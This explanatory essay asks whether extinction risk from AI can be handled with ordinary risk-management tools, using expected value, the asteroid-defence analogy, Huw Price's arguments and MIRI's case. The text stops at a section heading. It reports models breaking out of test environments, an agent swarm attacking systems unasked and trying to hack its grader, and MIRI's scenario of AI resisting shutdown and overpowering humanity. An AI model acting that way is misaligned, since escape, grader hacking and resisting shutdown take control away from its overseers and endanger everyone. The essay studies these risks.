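# Should extinction risk from AI be managed like other unlikely disasters?

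## Extinction risk from AI and the usual ways of managing unlikely disasters

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of every human. Governments and companies have long managed the risk of other unlikely disasters, such as pandemics, dam failures, reactor accidents and asteroid strikes. They usually estimate how likely each disaster is and how much harm it would do, add it to a list, spend roughly in proportion to those estimates, and review the list every year or two. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about whether this method suits AI, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because the method rests on assumptions that AI may not meet.

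### The warning of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, mainly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.) He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by about 2030. Two days later the posts had more than 150 million views, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

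Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

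Unlike earlier resignations, this one drew agreement from people still in their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In his reply to Coxon, quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

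These statements differ in ways that are easy to miss. Coxon reported what other people think *could* happen by about 2030, and gave no number. Hubinger gave his own number, over ten years. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI shared the alarm but did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". A month earlier, he had told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

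The warning followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (ABC7 Los Angeles, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Marks cited the break-outs himself, writing that nobody had asked the models to do it and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

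The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, was among those unmoved. Within two days, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He granted that AI already does real harm and that Coxon was well placed to testify to what his colleagues think, but denied that this testimony was much evidence about whether humanity will survive. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not simply be unplugged (Marcus accepts none of this about present systems), someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together would lead to everyone's death. Marcus had never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He also thought that a decade of talk about doom had mostly made the AI companies richer and more powerful.

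Officials in Washington were blunter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" of fears and argued that the free market, cooperation across the industry and work with the government could mitigate the harms. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump said the same day that he had no concerns about extinction and was worried about losing the race with China. By the following Monday, Trump was calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Neither man offered a probability. Michael's claim that existing institutions can cope could be right or wrong whatever the odds of extinction are.

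Many critics suspected a sales pitch, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. The suspicion fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Constantin (2026) noted in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. It is now hard to doubt that many people inside the laboratories believe in the danger. Their belief is some evidence that the danger is real, since they see models before the public does, but it does not settle the question.

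### The 2023 statement

Within a week of Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed it. Both had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at the statement's release, including Hinton.

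The sentence contains no probability, date or proposal. A reporter observed in The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of 'extinction' from AI technology should be 'global priority'* (2023) that the signatories did not make clear what might become extinct. The Center deliberately kept the statement short to make it easier to voice the concern and to show how many experts took it seriously. Its brevity also allowed people who agreed on little else to sign.

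The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can support opposite conclusions about how to manage extinction risk from AI. Both dangers are already on national lists of risks, so the signatories can be read as asking governments to add AI. But governments mostly prepare for pandemics by watching for outbreaks and stockpiling medicines, while they have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons themselves. The comparison doesn't settle which approach they should take to AI.

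### What the terms mean

Extinction risk, in the strict sense, is the risk that every human dies. Existential risk is broader and also includes any permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to govern its own future, for instance if some people survived under a human or machine regime that nobody could ever remove. A disaster that killed half the world's population would not count as either kind of catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. One of the dangers that worry researchers most is loss of control, meaning AI systems that nobody can direct or stop. The other broad danger is that people might use powerful AI to make weapons.

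Insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Anyone comparing two estimates needs to know which outcomes each person counted and over how many years.

Risk has a more settled meaning. In safety engineering, it combines the probability and severity of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, start from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition, which has three parts: a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood, and its consequences. People most often leave out the scenario, which runs from a hazard, the source of danger, through a chain of steps to a harm. Touzet and colleagues stress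 that what an AI model can do is a hazard and not yet a risk. A model that can break into computers is a hazard, and the break-outs of 2026 showed that such models exist. Marcus thinks the chain of steps from that hazard to everyone's death is missing.

A likelihood can be either a frequency or a subjective probability. Insurers can work out how often houses burn down by counting fires, which gives them a frequency. A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. Weather forecasters also express degrees of belief, but we can check them, because it should rain on about ten out of a hundred days with a 10% chance of rain. Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability that we can't check this way, because there are no past human extinctions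 to count and nobody would be left to count one if it happened. Surveys of AI researchers, which have produced typical answers of 5% to 10%, collect many such beliefs but don't turn them into a frequency.

Expected value is the standard way to put likelihood and consequence together. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each v is the value of one possible outcome and each p is its probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. If the values are losses, the same sum gives the expected loss. If a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and its failure would cost $2 billion, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A new spillway that halved the chance of failure would reduce the expected loss by $100,000 a year, so on this reasoning the owner should build it if it costs less than that.

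The formula requires a number for every p and every v. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. AI has some features of deep uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data and to outsiders' poor access to the models. They add that developers create these systems by fitting billions of numbers to data, rather than designing each part as aeroplane engineers do, so they have no blueprint from which to predict how a system will behave. Published guesses at p(doom) range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

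### The management cycle

Risk managers in most fields repeat much the same five steps, although textbooks divide the work differently. The dam example illustrates these steps.

Engineers first identify what could go wrong, such as a flood that overtops the wall, an earthquake, or water slowly eroding a channel through the foundations, and then assess each scenario. For floods, they can use decades of river records. For a failure that has never happened, they can break the accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the probabilities, which is called probabilistic risk assessment.

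The next step is to rank the dam against other risks, because money is limited. Risk managers mostly use two simple tools for this. A risk register is a maintained list that gives each risk a likelihood, an impact, an owner responsible for it, and a planned response. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other, which makes it easy to see which risks are both likely and severe. Britain's National Risk Register uses such a grid to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Some regulators add a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity must stop or change regardless of its benefits.

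Then the owner has to do something about each risk, and the textbooks offer four treatments:

| Treatment | What it means | For the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Give up the activity that creates the risk | Drain the reservoir |
| Reduce | Make the harm less likely or less severe | Build a spillway; install sirens downstream |
| Transfer | Have someone else bear the cost | Buy insurance |
| Accept | Live with what remains | Keep a reserve fund and carry on |

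The last step is review. New rain records arrive, a town grows up downstream, and the managers revise the estimates and go round again.

Strategies for low-probability risks apply this cycle to rare, severe events: assess, rank, reduce in proportion to expected loss, prepare, and review. The cycle has a record of working, partly because people can make moderate mistakes and correct them later. Human extinction is hard to fit into the table above. Nobody can transfer the risk, because no insurers or claimants would be left. Accepting it is also a problem, because a few companies would be doing so on behalf of eight billion people. That leaves reducing or avoiding the risk, and much of the disagreement over AI is between people who would reduce it while development continues and people who would avoid it by stopping development.

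### Asteroids, the model case

The cycle has worked well for at least one danger that could in principle end humanity, the impact of a large asteroid. An asteroid about ten kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago and wiped out all the dinosaurs except the birds, and a similar impact could happen again.

NASA began by surveying near-Earth asteroids, and in 1998 it adopted the goal of finding 90% of those more than one kilometre wide, which are large enough that an impact could damage climate and harvests across the planet. Astronomers photograph the same patch of sky several times in a night, look for points of light that move against the stars, and use that movement to calculate an orbit. They passed the 90% mark around 2010. By then, the US Congress had set a harder target of finding 90% of objects more than 140 metres wide by 2020. Astronomers missed that deadline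 and have found somewhat under half of these objects.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had by then tracked about 95% of those asteroids and found none on course to hit us, so the figure for the next hundred years fell to about 1 in 120,000. Suppose, for illustration, that such an impact would kill a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. Expected deaths then fall from roughly 1,300 a year to fewer than 70. This drop came entirely from better knowledge, since no asteroid had been deflected. It could be trusted because the estimate rested on impact frequencies and celestial mechanics.

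Astronomers can also correct their estimates for a single object quickly. In December 2024 they found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide and large enough to destroy a city. By February 2025 NASA gave it a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Within about a week, further observations lowered the estimate to nearly zero.

After the survey, NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that circled a larger one about every twelve hours. The minimum goal was to change the time of that orbit by 73 seconds, and the impact changed it by more than half an hour. The mission cost about $325 million. NASA's planetary defence programme has cost less than $400 million a year, out of an agency budget of around $25 billion. Few people think this is far too little, or that the risk from asteroids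 should stop us doing anything else. Some risk remains, chiefly from comets that could arrive from the outer solar system with only months of warning, and governments in effect accept it.

Several features of the asteroid case make it this manageable, and each is worth holding up against AI:

- Astronomers can count and measure the hazard, and the laws that govern it are known to many decimal places.
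- Craters and smaller impacts supply a real frequency. The meteor that burst over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 injured well over a thousand people and killed none.
- Nobody is building asteroids. No company profits from larger ones, and no country fears that a rival will get there first.
- The hazard stays the same while people study it, and it does not adapt to their defences.
- For large objects the warning time is likely to be decades.
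- Engineers could try the remedy on a harmless object first, and a failed test would have cost money and nothing more.
- The remedy is cheap, and almost nobody loses by it.

Even the risk from asteroids depends partly on human choices. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who learns to push an asteroid away from Earth also learns how to push one towards it. They thought this misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts, and advised against building deflection systems too early. The natural odds of a hazard don't describe the whole risk once people can make it worse.

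People create the hazard from AI themselves, and they disagree about how that should affect its management. Some think governments should manage extinction risk from AI as they manage other unlikely disasters, with estimates, registers and proportionate spending. They would treat it as a background threat, meaning a standing, unlikely danger that shares causes with smaller and more frequent harms. Opponents reject the label "low-probability" and want to halt or slow development of the AI that poses the risk. Another group sets aside the probability of extinction and works on specific harms and on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause.

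## The case for managing it like other unlikely disasters

Anyone who wants governments to manage extinction risk from AI through the ordinary cycle must first explain why they should spend time on something that will probably never happen. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers this with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) calls this a basic rule of safety in any hazardous activity and complains that well-qualified people forget it when they talk about AI.

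### Icebergs and the burden of proof

Price's first example is the *Titanic*, whose captain had warnings of ice and did not slow down. Even if he thought a collision quite unlikely, he would still have been wrong to carry on at speed, because slowing down would have delayed the ship by a few hours and the collision killed about 1,500 people. Price's other example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. They argued for hours for a delay, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

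By expected value, the larger a possible loss is, the less likely it has to be to justify a given precaution. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is greater than C/L. A $1 million precaution against a $10 million loss is worth taking if the loss is more than 10% likely. Against a $10 billion loss, the same precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 10,000.

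Price also draws on the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who pointed out that good institutions choose which mistakes to risk. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to convict few innocent ones. Prosecutors carry the heavier burden of proof because a wrongful conviction does more damage than a wrongful acquittal. Price argues that with extinction, the burden falls on whoever wants to dismiss the worry.

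Price therefore objected when the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". He took no side on whether the danger was real, but argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out with the certainty that the stakes demand, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley were worried. He would presumably make a similar complaint about Gary Marcus, who points out that nobody has explained how a clever machine would get from having a motive to killing everyone. The lack of an explanation is a good reason to doubt the danger, but it doesn't justify being nearly certain that there is none.

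Some simple algebra supports Price here. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A safety argument can show that the risk is tiny if the argument is sound, but it has no bearing on the risk if the argument is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that a few people feared might destroy the Earth. For many arguments, the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 1,000. Even if it was only 1 in 10,000 in this case, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have had to be under 0.15% to keep expected deaths below about 1,000 among the 6.5 billion people then alive. Similarly, if someone is 99% sure that an argument that AI could never kill everyone is sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it were not, they should put the overall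 risk at no less than 1 in 2,000.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is crude partly because nobody knows what in AI corresponds to a flight. Taken at face value, though, it means that the risk Evan Hubinger estimates, more than 10% in a decade, is at least a million times too high. That is awkward for anyone who cites Price in favour of ordinary management, since a regulator who believed an aircraft was that dangerous would ground it. But advocates of ordinary management need only Price's rule about what we should pay attention to, and can use it without adopting his aviation figure as the limit on what we should permit.

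Price raises two objections to the rule himself. The first is that the probabilities for AI are not objective, but neither were those for *Challenger*, and risk managers routinely work with contested expert judgements because they have nothing better. The second is that the rule might forbid almost anything, provided that someone imagines a big enough disaster. Price grants that this is reasonable but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He also thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". So he does not regard extinction from AI as a low-probability risk.

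Price developed the rule partly by studying cold fusion, a supposed source of energy that most physicists dismissed soon after its announcement in 1989. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price worried that scientists might dismiss a warning of catastrophe just as hastily. A later paper on the same episode, *Gatekeeping* (2026), adds that a wrong dismissal can also do harm by causing us to miss something good. The same reasoning gives some weight to AI's possible benefits, such as new medicines, which a mistaken halt would delay. The rule forbids ignoring the risk but doesn't specify how much to give up to reduce it.

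The mathematician Timothy Gowers has taken roughly this attitude. He agreed to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could take 0.1% off the probability of extinction, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

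### The background-threat argument

Price's rule gets extinction onto the list of risks but leaves open how much effort it deserves compared with everything else there. One answer treats extinction as a background threat behind the harms that AI does now:

1. Extinction through AI is possible but unlikely in any period for which governments and companies plan.
2. The things that could cause it, such as unreliable systems, weak oversight and poor security, already cause harm today.
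3. Measures against those causes reduce both the present harms and the chance of extinction.
4. Extinction should therefore be a standing concern with spending in proportion, while most effort goes to present harms.

Different people hold different parts of this argument, and some who supply one premise reject another.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, offers the most concrete support for the first premise. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he described how his team looked for ways AI could kill every human with nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate. Their hypothesis was that no scenario would clearly work, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Even if AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of us would leave more than 800,000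 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might come closer, but AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. But the team found that a few hundred megatons of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide would make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could get them made without anyone noticing.

Vermeer concluded that AI could cause human extinction, but only with great difficulty. AI would have to adopt extinction as an aim, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and then keep operating without them. These findings are better evidence that extinction would be difficult than that it is unlikely, because his team didn't examine whether AI would try, and how difficult a task is depends on who attempts it. The Existential Risk Observatory,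 a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI already in control could take its time and cause extinction later. Others don't accept that extinction is unlikely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

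Whether a risk counts as unlikely also depends on the length of the planning period. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 0.5% over a five-year plan, which many risk managers would call unlikely. A manager who only looked five years ahead could call it unlikely in every plan, despite the 1 in 10 chance over the century.

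The clearest source for the second premise is *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect its signatures. They argue that many AI harms have the same causes. Developers don't know how to make systems that reliably do what they intend. For example, a hospital algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and so discriminated against Black patients. Companies also compete to release products quickly and answer to few people when things go wrong. Brauner and Chan think human extinction could result if these problems persist as AI becomes more powerful, and neither of them calls that outcome improbable.

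Present harms could also matter by weakening us. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an earlier version of Price's article, gives the example of algorithms that addict people to their phones. If these contribute to a mental health crisis, they make every other threat harder to deal with.

The third premise needs separate support, because problems with the same cause do not always have the same remedy. A company can stop a chatbot from insulting its users by filtering the output, without learning why the model produced the insults. Brauner and Chan propose measures that do more than filter output: public oversight of the computing power and data that companies use, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer. Auditors who check models for bias could later check them for attempts to escape human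 control. Vermeer agrees that the responsible development practices that reduce extinction risk would also reduce lesser, more certain harms. He recommends safety research even to people who don't believe in the extinction risk, along with fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would help whether or not AI caused the disaster.

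Against this, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) warned that a focus on rogue AI might make more likely dangers worse, and that reckless or malicious people using AI would be able to do the same harm much sooner. If so, some measures against extinction would reduce present safety. The third premise is most plausible for audits, security and reliability research, and much less plausible for measures that concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

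### Dividing the effort

People who accept the fourth step have described it in several ways. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, wants policymakers to keep unlikely catastrophes "on the radar" but give priority to risks they can already measure and reduce. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) points out that people may never agree on the odds of extinction but can agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits. She answers the objection that such modest rules will not scale up to superintelligence by replying that strict aircraft standards grew out of early inspections, through decades of learning from failures. Her reply is convincing if there are also decades to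 learn from AI's failures, and if people survive those failures.

The philosophers Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher come closest to applying the standard management cycle as it stands. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), they suggest that the short-term and long-term camps put all their worries on one risk matrix. They tentatively place human extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They also borrow two principles from the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. Proportionality requires that the effort spent on each risk reflect its level. Alignment, which here has nothing to do with an AI's aims, requires that the responses to different risks fit together.

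Sætra and Danaher compare AI to a company that makes chemicals and emits a lot of carbon. One executive worries about spills, while another worries that the whole business has no future. A sensible board would listen to both, prevent spills now and prepare to change the business over the longer term. They stress that recognising a risk does not oblige anyone to act on it at once. A company could accept the 2023 extinction statement and tolerate the risk for now, or stop some of its work, as an open letter that year asked.

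The comparison shows that two worries need not compete, but it gives weaker support to the idea that tolerating the risk is safe. When a chemicals company misjudges its future, it goes bankrupt and its staff find other jobs, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction. Sætra and Danaher start from the view that extinction is unlikely, but they say a proper assessment could change that. They also don't expect to persuade critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who sees talk of extinction as a distraction created by powerful people and would have little interest in helping to fill in a risk matrix.

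Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that policymakers and researchers have limited resources and should devote most of their time to urgent present harms, while recognising that companies must solve the existential problem before they build generally intelligent systems. Work on today's misbehaving models might also provide clues to that later problem. Much of this argument depends on general intelligence being remote, and the essay found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim is now out of date, because AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. By the essay's own reasoning, the existential problem should now get a larger share of the effort than the essay recommended in July 2025.

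The likelihood of a disaster should affect how much effort goes to it rather than to other problems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the main arguments for existential risk from AI may make work on other problems, such as poverty and global health, relatively more attractive. In an essay that Welborn (2026) reposted as *How to Worry About AI*, the policy writer Oren Cass calls for a pragmatic approach to both AI and climate policy, between catastrophism and complacency. He admits that he may habitually reject every prediction of cataclysm, which would serve him badly if one really were imminent.

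### If a premise is wrong

Suppose Cass's habit has misled him, and the first premise is false while the second and third are true. If Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is right, expected deaths would average about 80 million a year, more than the 60 million or so people who now die each year from all causes. Audits and better security would be even more worthwhile. But if they halved the risk, 5% would remain, which no ordinary regulator would accept for anything else. Spending in proportion to the risk would be on the scale of a war effort, and present harms would no longer be funded first.

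Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per decade means about 800,000 expected deaths a year, more than malaria causes. A low probability alone therefore does not justify giving most effort to present harms. Someone who favors that division has to believe that the probability is far lower than this, that extra money for preventing extinction would achieve little, or that work on present harms would also remove most of the extinction risk.

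Suppose instead that extinction is unlikely but has its own causes and needs its own remedies, as asteroid strikes do. NASA's search for asteroids doesn't reduce everyday harms, nor does better road safety reduce the risk of an impact. A standing programme with a proportionate budget still makes sense, so the first half of the conclusion holds, but governments can no longer save money by relying on measures against everyday harms. A government that cut its research on loss of control because it already had good rules on bias and fraud would leave the larger danger unaddressed.

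The measures could also help with both problems and still not be enough. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, treats the probability of extinction as rising with dangerous capability and falling with defensive capacity. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he argues that private companies have strong incentives to build dangerous capability and weak incentives to build defenses. Even if every audit and safeguard worked as intended, the risk could still grow each year because capability was growing faster than defenses.

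### How much is proportionate?

The word "proportionate" is largely empty until someone gives a number, and Kasirzadeh, Sætra and Danaher, and Brookings don't give one. A government that spent nothing could claim to follow their advice as easily as one that spent 5% of national income.

The best reply comes from the third premise. If better security for AI models would prevent enough theft and fraud to pay for itself, a government should require it whatever the odds of extinction. Many of the first steps are like this, and arguing over p(doom) before taking them wastes time. The odds matter for measures whose other benefits would not cover their cost, such as research on controlling superintelligence or a slowdown that delayed useful products, and these are also the measures people fight about.

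A rough number may be enough for deciding how much to spend. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right amount was, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His models suggest at least 1% of GDP. Whatever the right figure is, Leigh gives reasons to expect governments to spend too little: the costs come now, other countries can benefit without paying, the people with most to gain have not been born and so cannot vote, and ministers get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. He compares prevention to insurance, which people sensibly buy against fires they do not expect to have. Home insurers, however, know that about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, and there is no comparable known rate for extinction from AI.

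In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Daniel Carpenter (2026) argues that a government could start producing the missing numbers for AI. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. This would work best for disasters that insurers and claimants would survive, such as an AI-run attack on a power grid. For extinction, insurers could at most price the early steps, and someone would still have to guess how often those steps lead to everyone's death.

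## The case that the risk is too likely and too final for such treatment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI probably will cause human extinction, so they consider calling it a low-probability risk the central mistake. Audits, insurance and a proportionate budget suit disasters that probably won't happen. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Soares is its president. They titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" being superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem*, which its staff wrote independently of the book, makes much the same case more briefly. In it, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

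### The argument

MIRI begins with the point that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, so they can't say why a model made a particular choice. Geoffrey Hinton has likened writing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

A system that grows in this way is likely to acquire aims that nobody chose. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour while training lasts. MIRI compares this to human appetite. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who like sugar and fat, a taste that served them well before junk food existed. An AI system could likewise behave well in training and pursue something else once its circumstances changed.

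Timothy Gowers used to think the argument failed at about this point. His main objection, in an unreleased three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025, was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. MIRI answers with the example of the chess program Stockfish, which keeps working towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and we can see this without assuming it has desires. Companies are trying to build systems that pursue long tasks with the same persistence, because they are useful. A person who tries to switch off such a system or change its aim is an obstacle to its task.

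MIRI next argues that such a system could win. It sees no reason for progress to stop at the level of the best humans. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days. MIRI compares superintelligence to, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than we do, which gives them about 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but says they would still develop technology much faster than their opponents. The AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. People use energy and materials that would help with almost any aim, and they might build a rival AI. The heat and waste from huge engineering projects could also make the Earth uninhabitable within months. This is an attempt at the chain of steps that Gary Marcus says he has never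 seen anyone lay out well.

Finally, developers could not try again after an extinction. They can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on those methods for the first system that could.

Someone who gives each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it happen, ends up at about 41%, so fairly serious doubts still leave a probability that few people would call low. Reaching 90% requires giving each step about a 97% chance, so MIRI's figure requires great confidence at every step. A firmer sceptic who gives each step a 20% chance ends up below 0.2%.

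The evidence for the steps is uneven. The idea that AI acquires unintended aims gained support in the summer of 2026 from what Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. There is much less evidence that AI could defeat all of humanity, because no superintelligence exists to observe, and Michael Vermeer's team at RAND found extinction hard to bring about even on purpose. A reviewer for Lawfare judged the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven.

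### A newcomer's reading

Gowers had always worried more about climate change than about extinction from AI. He put off reading about extinction because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without trying hard to reduce it. When another mathematician gave him the book at a conference dinner, he read it within 24 hours. He found it useful for organising his thoughts and better than he had expected, partly because he had seen poor reviews.

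He now describes his earlier objections as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. He hasn't become a convert, and considers himself far too uncertain to press any particular view on his readers. He asks only that people who dismiss the risk for layer-1 reasons learn the standard replies and answer them. That is a fair request, but it is better evidence that common objections are weak than that the danger is large, since the standard replies can also be wrong.

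### Two claims that people run together

People who reject the label "low-probability" usually claim both that extinction is likely and that AI is the wrong kind of hazard for ordinary management. Either claim could be true without the other. Seasonal flu is certain to kill many people every year, and health agencies manage it routinely, adjusting the vaccine as the virus changes. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, by contrast, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this extremely unlikely, but they couldn't safely test it, so they did the calculations first.

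The first claim doesn't require an estimate as high as MIRI's 90%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade would be enough. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks that human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. A sympathetic reader of Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Book Review*, would change their title to "everyone (probably) dies" but still thinks it highly unwise to build superintelligence under present conditions. These are all personal judgements, and the first claim fails if they are badly wrong. The second claim would still hold, because it depends on the structure of the hazard.

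### Why ordinary management might fail even at low odds

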